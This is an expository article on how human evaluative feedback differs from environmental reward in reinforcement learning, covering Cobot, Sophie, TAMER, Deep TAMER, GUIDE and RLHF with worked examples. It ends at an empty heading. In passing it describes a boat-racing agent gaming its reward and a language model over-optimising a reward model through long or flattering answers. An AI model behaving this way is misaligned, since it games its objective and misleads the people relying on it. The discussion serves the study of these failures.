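# How human evaluative feedback differs from environmental reward

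## Two signals and the terms for comparing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a fixed function assigns to each step the learner takes. People can also train the learner by watching it act and telling it whether they like what they see. If a learner in a maze takes the correct turning near the entrance, its reward for that step is zero because the exit is still far away, but a person watching says "good".

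The zero and the "good" concern the same step, and neither is a mistake. It is hard to decide how the learner should interpret the "good". Researchers have treated such a signal as a reward to maximise, as a complete judgement of the action, as evidence of what the person wants and as a comparison with some baseline. If the person explains herself in words, the signal may also contain information that a number cannot express. These interpretations lead to different learning algorithms and sometimes to very different behaviour.

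The situation is common outside mazes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The game is notoriously hard for reinforcement learners because points are rare, but a trainer watching it can still approve when the agent jumps over a skull and disapprove when it hits one, regardless of the score.

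### The vocabulary of reward

At each step the learner is in some state and picks an action. The state is everything about the learner's situation that bears on the choice, such as the image on the screen or the angles of a robot's joints. The learner's policy is its rule for picking actions, which may choose one action in each state or spread probabilities over several. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns the step a number, the environmental reward. This function normally stays fixed during learning, and "the best policy" has a definite meaning only while it does.

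A reinforcement learner tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards from a step onward, with later rewards weighted less. The discount factor, or gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. For example, a reward that comes two steps later is multiplied by gamma squared. A learner with a gamma of 0 is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward, while one with a gamma close to 1 will accept a long wait for a reward.

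How much return to expect from a state depends on what the learner does next, so every such expectation belongs to a particular policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s for a learner that follows the policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the link between the two, which in words runs:

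Q(s, a) = reward for the step + gamma × average V of the state that follows

(Zhang and colleagues omit the gamma from the same equation, presumably by mistake, since their definition of V includes it.) The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. When the policy is the best possible one, Q and the advantage are called optimal Q and optimal advantage. An optimal advantage is never above zero, because no action is better than the one the best policy takes.

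When a reward arrives late, the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem.

### A corridor with two cells and a goal

A corridor of three cells, A, B and the goal, is enough to show how these quantities differ. The learner can move left or right. If it moves left in A, it hits the wall and stays in A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, every other step gives 0, and gamma is 0.9.

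Suppose the learner goes right in A and receives a reward of 0. If it goes right again, it receives a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted back to A, so the optimal Q of the first step is 0.9. The best return the learner can expect from A is also 0.9, so the first step loses nothing and its optimal advantage is 0. A bare policy label records only whether the best policy would have taken the same step, so the label here is "correct".

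A learner that goes right only half the time, as if tossing a coin in each cell, needs slightly more arithmetic, since it may wander back:

V(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(A)

V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 × V(B) + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(A)

The solution is about 0.647 for A and 0.791 for B. Going right in A is worth 0.9 × 0.791, or about 0.712, to this learner, so the step's advantage is 0.712 − 0.647, or about +0.065.

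| Quantity | "Right" in A | "Left" in A |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental reward | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal Q | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.09 |
| Policy label | correct | wrong |
| Advantage for a learner that goes right half the time | +0.065 | −0.065 |

The reward is 0 for both steps, so a person who says "good" to one and "bad" to the other cannot be reporting the reward. She could be reporting any of the other four quantities, since all of them are higher for right than for left, but they are not interchangeable. Wasting a step against the wall still has an optimal Q of 0.81, and "bad" is an odd word for a positive value. If she is reporting the optimal advantage, "good" means only "no fault", because the correct step scores exactly 0. The advantage in the bottom row also changes as the learner improves. Once the learner goes right nine times in ten, the advantage of the same step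 is down to about 0.01, so a person whose praise followed that number would have almost stopped praising, while one whose praise followed the optimal Q would carry on as before. She may also be reporting none of these quantities, and her "good" may be a new reward added to the environment's, in which case the learner may come to prefer pacing between A and B to reaching the goal.

The corridor also suggests how useful a well-timed "good" can be. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, it moves the entry for that step towards the reward just received plus gamma times the highest entry for the next state. Suppose the table starts at zero and each update moves the entry all the way to that target. On the first direct run to the goal, the step out of A changes nothing because the entries for B are still zero. The step out of B then raises its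 own entry to 1, but the entry for "right" in A doesn't rise to 0.9 until the second run. With ten cells before the goal, the entry for the first cell wouldn't change until the tenth direct run, and none of this learning can start until the learner has reached the goal by chance. A person watching can approve of the first step on the first run.

However, her feedback creates its own credit problem. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people always respond some time after the action and may have either one state or a whole sequence in mind. If the learner has already reached B when she presses the button, it is unclear which step she meant. Designers commonly add a parameter for how many past steps a press covers, though some instead pause the learner after every step. In one experiment they describe, where people trained a learner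 by hand to play a bowling game, a small change in the assumed timing of feedback had a large effect on performance.

### What counts as evaluative feedback

Evaluative feedback is a person's signal of how desirable an observed action or stretch of behaviour is. Najar and Chetouani list the forms researchers have tried: any number from −1 to 1, either +1 or −1, a spoken "Good!" or "Bravo!" with no negative counterpart, and a choice between "correct" and "wrong". Trainers have given this feedback by button, voice and gesture, and researchers have also read it from the electrical activity of the trainer's brain.

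Najar and Chetouani use "critique" as another name for evaluative feedback in general, but it is more useful to reserve the word for evaluative feedback on particular actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues describe a learner that alternates between practising in its world and critique sessions, in which the user looks through a recorded run and marks whichever actions she chooses as good or bad. This is a binary critique. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi distinguish it from a scalar-valued critique, in which the size of the number also matters, and they note that the numbers people give tend to be far from ideal as a reward. A verbal critique gives the reason in words. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) imagine an owner who tells her household robot that it handled the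 duster badly and might have damaged the glasses; a binary critique would leave out the risk to the glasses.

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons count as evaluative feedback. In a comparison, a person watches two runs and picks the better one without grading either. Zhang and colleagues put such preferences in a separate category, whereas Najar and Chetouani, and Metz and colleagues, count them as a form of evaluative feedback. The wider definition seems better, because the person is still judging behaviour she has seen, though her judgement is relative, unlike the absolute judgement of a button press. It also covers the most widespread use of human judgement in machine learning, the training of language models. For this training, people typically pick the better of two answers, developers fit a function called a reward model to those choices, and the language model then trains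 on the reward model's scores. Metz and colleagues observe that comparisons so dominate this work that many people take "human feedback" to mean only comparisons.

Evaluation differs from three other ways of teaching: demonstration, instruction and correction. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task herself. An instruction specifies what the learner should do next, whereas feedback concerns what it has already done. A correction also comes after the action, but it supplies the right action, while evaluation only judges the one taken. In the corridor, someone who walks from A to the goal is demonstrating, "go right" is an instruction, and "you should have gone right" is a correction. "Bad", after a step to the left, is evaluative feedback. Because the corridor offers only two actions, "bad" gives the learner as much information as the correction. For a robot arm with seven degrees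 of freedom, it gives far less, because it rules out one movement and leaves countless others.

Evaluation has the advantage of requiring less of the teacher. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), the trainer need not be an expert at performing the task. She only has to judge it accurately, as a sports coach does with a professional athlete. There is some evidence that the learner can surpass its teacher this way, since the hand-trained bowling program ended up playing better than the people who had trained it. That is only one game, and the learner still depends on how well the trainer judges.

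Working systems often mix different kinds of feedback. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm with a gamepad that carried both evaluation and correction. Every attempt starts with the label 1, so doing nothing counts as approval. If the arm makes an error that is easy to fix, the teacher corrects it by steering the arm back. If the error is not easy to fix, she presses a button, and every step from then on gets the label 0 until she presses it again.

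### Where the two signals differ

Environmental reward and evaluative feedback may both reach the learner as a single number, and software can treat them alike. They differ in who or what computes the signal, what the signal is about, and how the learner should use it.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two signals by their source. A reward function belongs to a specific environment, while evaluative advice comes from someone observing the learner or from some other outside source. But people write reward functions too, and often write them badly. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a program that drove a boat in a race and found that it could score more by hitting targets along the course than by heading for the finish, which its designers had not foreseen when they set the rule. Someone watching the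 boat would presumably have objected. The contrast is therefore mainly between a rule fixed beforehand, which returns the same number whenever the same step recurs, and a judgement made on the spot, rather than between people and nature. A person judging on the spot can notice what the rule's author missed. People also tire, however, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on. A reward model falls between the two because it computes the number with a function that people's judgements shaped.

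There is more disagreement about what the signal refers to. A reward concerns one step, and the learner accounts for consequences only by adding up the rewards that follow. Chisari and colleagues hold that evaluative feedback differs from a standard reward because the teacher already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. That fits the corridor, where the person says "good" in A because she can see the goal. But it is an assumption about people, and some methods don't make it. Zhang and colleagues divide the field into methods that treat feedback as an instantaneous rating, much like a reward, and methods that treat it as a rating that includes a forecast, much like a value. Such a forecast depends on how the learner is expected to behave later. Going right in A is worth 0.9 if the learner acts well from then on and 0.712 if it keeps tossing its coin, and the word "good" doesn't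 show which of these the person had in mind. Some trainers mean neither. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment with a simulated kitchen in which some users gave feedback in advance to steer what the learner would do next.

How the learner should respond depends on what the signal means. With environmental reward, it should maximise the long-run sum. If a person's signal already accounts for an action's future consequences, the learner can take the action it expects her to rate highest, without summing future signals. If the signal compares an action with current behaviour, the learner should make that action somewhat more or less likely, then wait for more feedback. Chisari and colleagues instead train their robot to imitate its own past steps, each weighted by its label. A step labelled 0 therefore has no effect on the training, and the robot does not learn to avoid it.

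MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in an experiment that both surveys by Zhang's group cite, tested several algorithms with synthetic feedback, which a program produced so that its meaning was known exactly. Whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm was designed for. Because the feedback was synthetic, the experiment cannot show which kind of feedback real trainers give, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may vary with the task and the person.

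## The view that feedback is a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to interpret a trainer's feedback is as a reward. The designer turns "good" into +1 and "bad" into −1, uses these numbers in place of the environmental reward, and has a standard algorithm maximise their long-run sum. Several early systems that learned from human trainers worked this way.

The method is easy for the trainer, who can use the same two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval, to teach a robot to find its way across a room or a program to play Tetris. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that such an interface does not depend on the task, and that the trainer sees what the learner has learned while she is still teaching. They also speculate that giving feedback takes less expertise and mental effort than giving demonstrations.

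Treating feedback as reward is also easy for the designer, because the algorithms need no changes. Q-learning uses the same arithmetic whether the reward comes from a game's score or a person's key press. If the task already has a reward, the designer can add the value of the person's feedback to it.

A more ambitious argument is that a learner that sums reward can work out the goal and then find a better route to it than its teacher knows. Knox and Stone give the example of a reward of 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. This reward doesn't specify a route, but a learner with a gamma of 1 still finds the shortest one, because each extra step lowers its total reward by 1. The trainer may never have thought of that route. If someone then blocks it, the learner can use the same reward to find the best detour. A myopic learner cannot plan like this, so the trainer has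 to teach the right action in each state and teach it again after any change, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging.

However, a designer wrote that reward of 0 and −1, and a person pressing two keys may give very different feedback. Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, which the algorithm maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants. A learner can succeed completely at the learning objective and still fail at the task. Whether the reward view works therefore depends on how people use the keys.

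### Cobot

The best-known early system ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chatted in virtual rooms and typed verbs to act on one another. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) gave Cobot, a program that already answered questions there, the ability to act unprompted and learn from users' responses. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two versions of a roll call, a word game in which one user announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in.

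Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Isbell and colleagues also counted gestures users were already making, treating a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. Cobot assigned any feedback that arrived before its next action to the current one, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as it would with any reward. Cobot kept separate estimates for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, which prevented one enthusiastic user from dominating its behaviour.

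Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. They came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer. For most of these people Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing nearly at random. The heaviest trainer, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and Cobot's behaviour in the room shifted towards them whenever User M appeared. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but this raised the probability of social commentary to 38%, compared with 11% by chance.

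The experiment failed by the usual measure, because a reinforcement learner's average reward should rise as it learns, and Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to boredom, since LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and to satisfied users who stopped responding. User M and User S both gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. An environment gives the same reward for the thousandth correct action as for the first, but a person who is content may say nothing, and a program that treats feedback as reward counts that silence as 0. Chisari and colleagues instead counted silence as approval when they trained a robot arm, but silence alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

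Cobot shows that a standard algorithm can learn preferences from sparse human feedback, although the clearest results come from two people and nobody could repeat the experiment in a living community. It provides much less evidence for the ambitious argument, because most users preferred one kind of remark over another regardless of context. A learner can satisfy such a preference by choosing the remark that gets the best immediate response, and it gains little from adding up future rewards.

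### What people did with a reward channel

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

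Trainers could not tell Sophie what to do, but at any moment they could drag the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They were told that if they clicked on an object while doing this, Sophie would know the message was about that object. Sophie's learning algorithm, ordinary Q-learning with a gamma of 0.75, actually ignored the object. The experimenters recorded it only to find out what people meant. Each trainer earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake task Sophie could finish alone.

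The instructions described all the messages as feedback, but many trainers used them to guide what Sophie did next. Eight of the trainers aimed fewer than half of their object messages at the last object Sophie had used. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, given while Sophie was facing the shelf. She had done nothing to earn this praise, so its only plausible meaning was "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such praise.

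Q-learning cannot use that meaning. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, and the trainer sends +1 for the empty bowl to encourage Sophie to pick it up next. The algorithm credits the turn instead. With the study's learning rate of 0.3 and a table that starts at zero, the message raises the entry for turning to 0.3 and leaves the entry for picking up the bowl at 0.

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were also positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that this was because Sophie was improving, but most trainers already leaned positive in the first quarter of the session, well before she behaved correctly. Some said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative messages because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to them. Either way, a maximiser counts encouragement as reward, and if most steps earn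 positive feedback, it may collect more by continuing than by finishing the cake.

The amount of feedback also changed. Trainers sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session. Many said that they gave more once they realised their feedback was working. Cobot's dedicated trainers, by contrast, gave less once it had learned what they wanted. These findings are compatible, since a trainer may become keener while the learner is improving and lose interest when it has little left to learn. But in both cases human reward depends on what the trainer currently thinks of the learner, whereas a standard reward function depends only on the state and the action. Feedback that increases over the session is also poorly timed, because reinforcement learners benefit most from early reward.

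Thomaz and colleagues concluded that designers should not treat human input as one more signal from the environment. Trainers were using a single channel for feedback, guidance and motivation, and the algorithm could interpret only the feedback. The researchers proposed separate channels for guidance and encouragement, and an agent that responds to a negative message by undoing its last action where it can. When Thomaz and Breazeal later gave trainers a separate button for encouragement, the trainers used the main channel less to encourage the agent. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned more quickly and effectively.

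The original study gives better evidence of what people meant by their feedback than of how much misinterpreting it hindered Sophie's learning. Seventeen of the 18 trainers taught her the task, even though her algorithm used much of their feedback in ways they did not intend. The study did not compare Q-learning with another algorithm, and its participants knew more about machine learning than most people do.

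The kitchen was also a weak test of the ambitious argument. One full recipe takes 28 actions, and with a gamma of 0.75 a reward for the last action counts for only about 0.0004 of its value at the first, so feedback on nearby actions will easily outweigh it. Knox and Stone noticed similarly heavy discounting across the field. Designers who write their own reward functions rarely set gamma below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7, and other systems that learned from human reward used 0.75 or 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead still shrank to about 0.13 of its value. Knox and Stone's own earlier method set gamma to 0. Researchers called the signal a reward but mostly avoided adding it up far into the future. Knox and Stone eventually got a learner with a gamma of 0.99 to succeed, but only in a task that never ended. There was some evidence that it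 had learned the goal as well as the route.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The reward view returned in a different form with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers instead of sending rewards while the learner acts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and finally train the language model on the reward model's scores.

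The second step needs a theory of how a hidden reward produces a visible choice. The usual theory is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every competitor a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. When people compare two clips of a robot or game agent, developers take the score of a clip to be the sum of the rewards within it, which is called its partial return. If the sums are S1 and S2, then:

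Probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^S1 / (e^S1 + e^S2)

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95, so the formula allows for inconsistent choices but makes them less likely as the gap widens. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists a dozen works from 2017 to 2022 that rely on this partial-return model, including several on language models.

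Fitting the reward model means searching for rewards that make people's choices probable. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the clip the person chose. If the model gave one clip a probability of 0.73 and the other 0.27, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training raises the rewards in chosen clips and lowers those in rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the model had given the person's choice the lowest probability.

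The corridor from the previous section shows a weakness in the theory. Stepping right and stepping left in A both bring an environmental reward of 0, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose equally often between clips of the two steps. Most people would surely choose the step towards the goal. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. If developers fit the partial-return model to such choices, it has to assign a higher reward to "right" than to "left". The fitted reward already includes the person's foresight about the goal, so a learner that sums it over future steps will count that foresight again.

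Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by a constant at every step. If someone adds 0.2 to the reward of every step in the corridor, both clips gain the same amount and the predicted choices stay the same, but the best behaviour changes. With a gamma of 0.9, pacing between A and B forever is now worth 2, while going straight from A to the goal is worth 1.28.

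Neither problem affects language models much, because the reward model usually gives a single score to a whole answer. The sum has one term, so there are no later rewards for gamma to discount, and adding a constant to every score makes no difference. Lambert notes that RLHF adjusts a model at the level of the response, whereas the earlier training on example answers adjusts it one token (a fragment of text) at a time.

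The third step brings a difficulty of its own. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that the language model can over-optimise it, which means that the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. The model may, for instance, learn to write longer answers or to flatter the reader. Developers therefore penalise it for drifting from the model they started with. In the usual version, the algorithm maximises the average of:

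score of the answer − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved. The developers choose β. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer four times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, whereas without it the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 and odds of about 2.7 to 1. The new model multiplies its original odds between the two answers by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. The same human judgements can therefore produce a gentle shift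 or near-certainty, depending on β, which the judges don't choose.

### Reward by construction

Developers construct much of what is called "reward" in RLHF. The human judges only say which answer they prefer. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so a score of −2 does not mean that anybody disliked the answer. The scale comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a consistent preference into a large difference in reward, even if every judge preferred the answer only slightly. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also comes from the developers, not from the judges or any environment.

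Developers can even do without the reward model. Lambert's book covers direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization. This method inverts the relation between scores and probabilities in the penalised objective, so that the language model's own probabilities replace the scores. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons. They use the same human data and Bradley-Terry formula as before, but don't compute a separate reward. This would make no sense for the score of a game, which exists whether or not anyone trains on it.

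RLHF thus keeps mainly the practical methods of the reward view. Developers can use existing algorithms, and people can judge answers on any subject through the same simple interface. Because developers ask people for comparisons and compute the rewards themselves, RLHF largely does without the claim that people naturally give rewards, which was tested with Cobot and Sophie.

Reward in the older sense is now used again, alongside RLHF. Lambert divides practice as of September 2026 into three kinds of training: fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (dominated by RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, the reward comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLHF was the centre of attention in early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, but is now one part of a longer process. Lambert associates it largely with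 style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and says verifiable rewards improve performance in domains where a check is possible.

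## The view that feedback is a complete judgement of an action

Before they studied discounting, Knox and Stone proposed an alternative to adding up a trainer's feedback. Their paper *TAMER* (2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, describes a learner that predicts the feedback its trainer would give to each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The learner ignores any environmental reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

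### The trainer has already looked ahead

A program that learns checkers from environmental reward typically receives 0 until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its moves mattered. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) contrasts this with feedback from a person watching the game. She may give negative feedback to a move that loses no pieces because she knows it will lead to trouble later. Her feedback comes soon after the move and already reflects her judgement of the move's long-term effects, so she has done the hard part of credit assignment.

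If a trainer's feedback is a complete judgement of an action, the learner can treat it as a label on that action. The task is then supervised learning, or fitting a function to labelled examples. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ for the learner's estimate of it. They consider it unnecessary to sum H over future steps, since choosing the action with the highest H in each state is already a policy.

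The learner makes the same choices with an inaccurate Ĥ as with H itself, provided that Ĥ ranks the actions within each state in the same order. The trainer never has to rank one state against another. When Knox and colleagues fitted feedback to states alone, ignoring actions, the learner made no appreciable progress. They explain that the trainer would then have had to rank every state correctly, whereas with actions she only has to make the best action in each state rank highest.

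The argument rests on a claim about people that Knox and colleagues called a conjecture and had not tested directly. They took the success of their Tetris learner as support for it.

### From a key press to a policy

At each step, the simplest version of TAMER checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. If she has, the learner compares her feedback with what it had predicted and adjusts its model to reduce the error. It then predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If she hasn't pressed a key, the learner skips only the adjustment, because she may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. Unlike TAMER, Cobot and Chisari and colleagues' robot arm learn from silence.

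This procedure has no separate way of trying new actions. A good trainer keeps giving negative feedback to an unwanted action until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, which the learner then tries. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, but they note that it fails for actions the trainer is unaware of or cannot value.

When the learner acts several times a second, the trainer cannot respond to one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each key press among recent steps, using a probability density for the delay between an action and the response to it. Each step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, and the credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone suggest a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, much like the distribution of reaction times that psychologists have measured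 in visual searches. They give no credit to steps less than 0.2 seconds before the press, because nobody reacts that fast.

The arithmetic is easier if all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely. Suppose the learner acts every 0.15 seconds and the trainer presses "good" 0.1 seconds into a step. The current step gets no credit. The four steps before it get 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, starting with the most recent. The learner averages its predictions for these steps, weighted by credit, and compares the result with the press. If every prediction was 0 and the press counts as +1, the error is 1. With a step size of 0.5 and a separate table entry for each step, the two middle entries rise by about 0.19 and the outer two by about 0.06.

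The density assigns feedback only to past behaviour. Most of Sophie's trainers praised a bowl or tray before she had picked it up, and Knox and colleagues expect trainers in general to do this. They compare it to an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner doesn't mind the staring, but TAMER would still assign the feedback to it. Knox and colleagues left feedback on intended actions to future work.

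### Why the fitted function works like Q

The learner fits Ĥ to immediate feedback, as if Ĥ were a reward function, but uses it to choose actions as if it were Q. This works because Q excludes later rewards when gamma is 0, so it equals the reward for the current step. Knox and Stone therefore describe TAMER's model of human reward as an action-value function too. *CREW* (2024), which presents a platform for research on teams of people and AI, similarly calls the model a "one-step myopic value function".

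With environmental reward, a gamma of 0 would give the learner no basis for choosing a direction in A, since both steps there earn a reward of 0. If a trainer instead says "good" when the learner goes right and "bad" when it goes left, Ĥ is +1 for right and −1 for left. A learner with a gamma of 0 then goes right even if it has never reached the goal.

However, Ĥ is not an estimate of the optimal Q. Optimal action values in neighbouring states constrain one another. For example, going right is worth 0.9 in A because it is worth 1 in B. But a trainer may give +1 in both states, or more in A than in B, and the learner will behave equally well. Once the learner has learned Ĥ, adding 0.2 to every value does not change its behaviour, although adding 0.2 to the corridor's rewards changed the best behaviour. This matters because people tend to give more positive feedback than negative.

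### Tetris and mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, where the learner chose where each falling piece should land. It made less than one choice per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. The model was a weighted sum of 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes. Nine people used two keys to train it, four of whom had no background in computer science. After two practice runs, each trained the learner for the run that counted. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's score:

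| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the algorithms it was compared with, but the best of them eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. The count of three games also excludes the trainers' own practice. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the learner further. Knox and Stone suspect that its peak was low because of how they updated the model, and perhaps because a weighted sum is too simple to represent people's feedback. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*,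 they mention an improved version that scored five to ten times as high, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

In the mountain car task, a car starts between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. This tests the argument about foresight more directly than Tetris does, because the car must sometimes drive away from the goal and the trainer has to recognise that as progress. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so Knox and Stone spread each piece of feedback uniformly over the period 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it. Nineteen people each trained the car for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run as practice.

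Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm known to do well on this task. They tuned one copy of Sarsa(λ) to do well over the first 3 attempts and another to do well over all 20. On average, TAMER consistently beat the first copy. It beat the second for the first five attempts, and then the two were about level. The five best trainers' cars outperformed both copies throughout, and the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the second. Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy sooner, but well-tuned reinforcement learners do better in the end.

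### Deep TAMER

Someone had to choose the features for Tetris by hand. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that learned the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, too many to learn from in a short session. The researchers therefore trained part of the network beforehand, without human feedback, to compress the images to 100 numbers. They also stored all the feedback and reused it, so 100 steps typically included four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

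Deep TAMER also changed how the error is calculated. Suppose two steps share the credit for a press of +1 equally, and the model predicts +2 for one and 0 for the other. The original TAMER calculates no error because the predictions average to +1. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the press separately and weights the squared error by credit, so it lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues think this better reflects the idea that feedback applies to individual actions.

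Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine outscored their own trainer. In that time, neither the original TAMER, given the same images, nor two deep reinforcement learners trained on the game's score learned anything useful. Other deep reinforcement learners had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

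The timing of the feedback complicates the argument about foresight. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. They were therefore judging a result they had seen, and the learner had to trace it back to the right action. Warnell and colleagues handled this delay with a uniform density reaching back 4 seconds, which places more than half the credit on moments at least 2 seconds old. The gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested places less than 1% there, and agents trained with it by eight people did worse. With the wider window, the learner did some of the credit assignment that the trainer was supposed to have done. This worked because the pins fall within seconds. In checkers, where a bad move may not show its effects for many turns, the learner would depend entirely on the trainer's foresight.

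### Later real-time systems

Researchers have continued to use TAMER with other kinds of feedback and other learners. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes a version that learns from recorded voice feedback and spreads each signal over a slow robot's last three actions. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) presents TAMER as a way for people who know little about robotics to teach a robot.

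In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, with 50 people who had no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Each person rated the agent continuously for 10 minutes by moving a mouse over a scale. GUIDE shifts this feedback back by a fixed 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the task, and treats it as reward with a gamma of 0.99. Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the trainer's feedback so that training can continue after the trainer leaves.

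GUIDE, which adds up human feedback, had a success rate up to 40 percentage points higher than an enhanced Deep TAMER in a game of hide-and-seek and a search for treasure in a maze. The two were close in bowling. However, GUIDE also received environmental reward, including 10 points for finding the treasure, whereas Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of GUIDE's advantage came from how each system interpreted that feedback.

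### What the trainer has to supply

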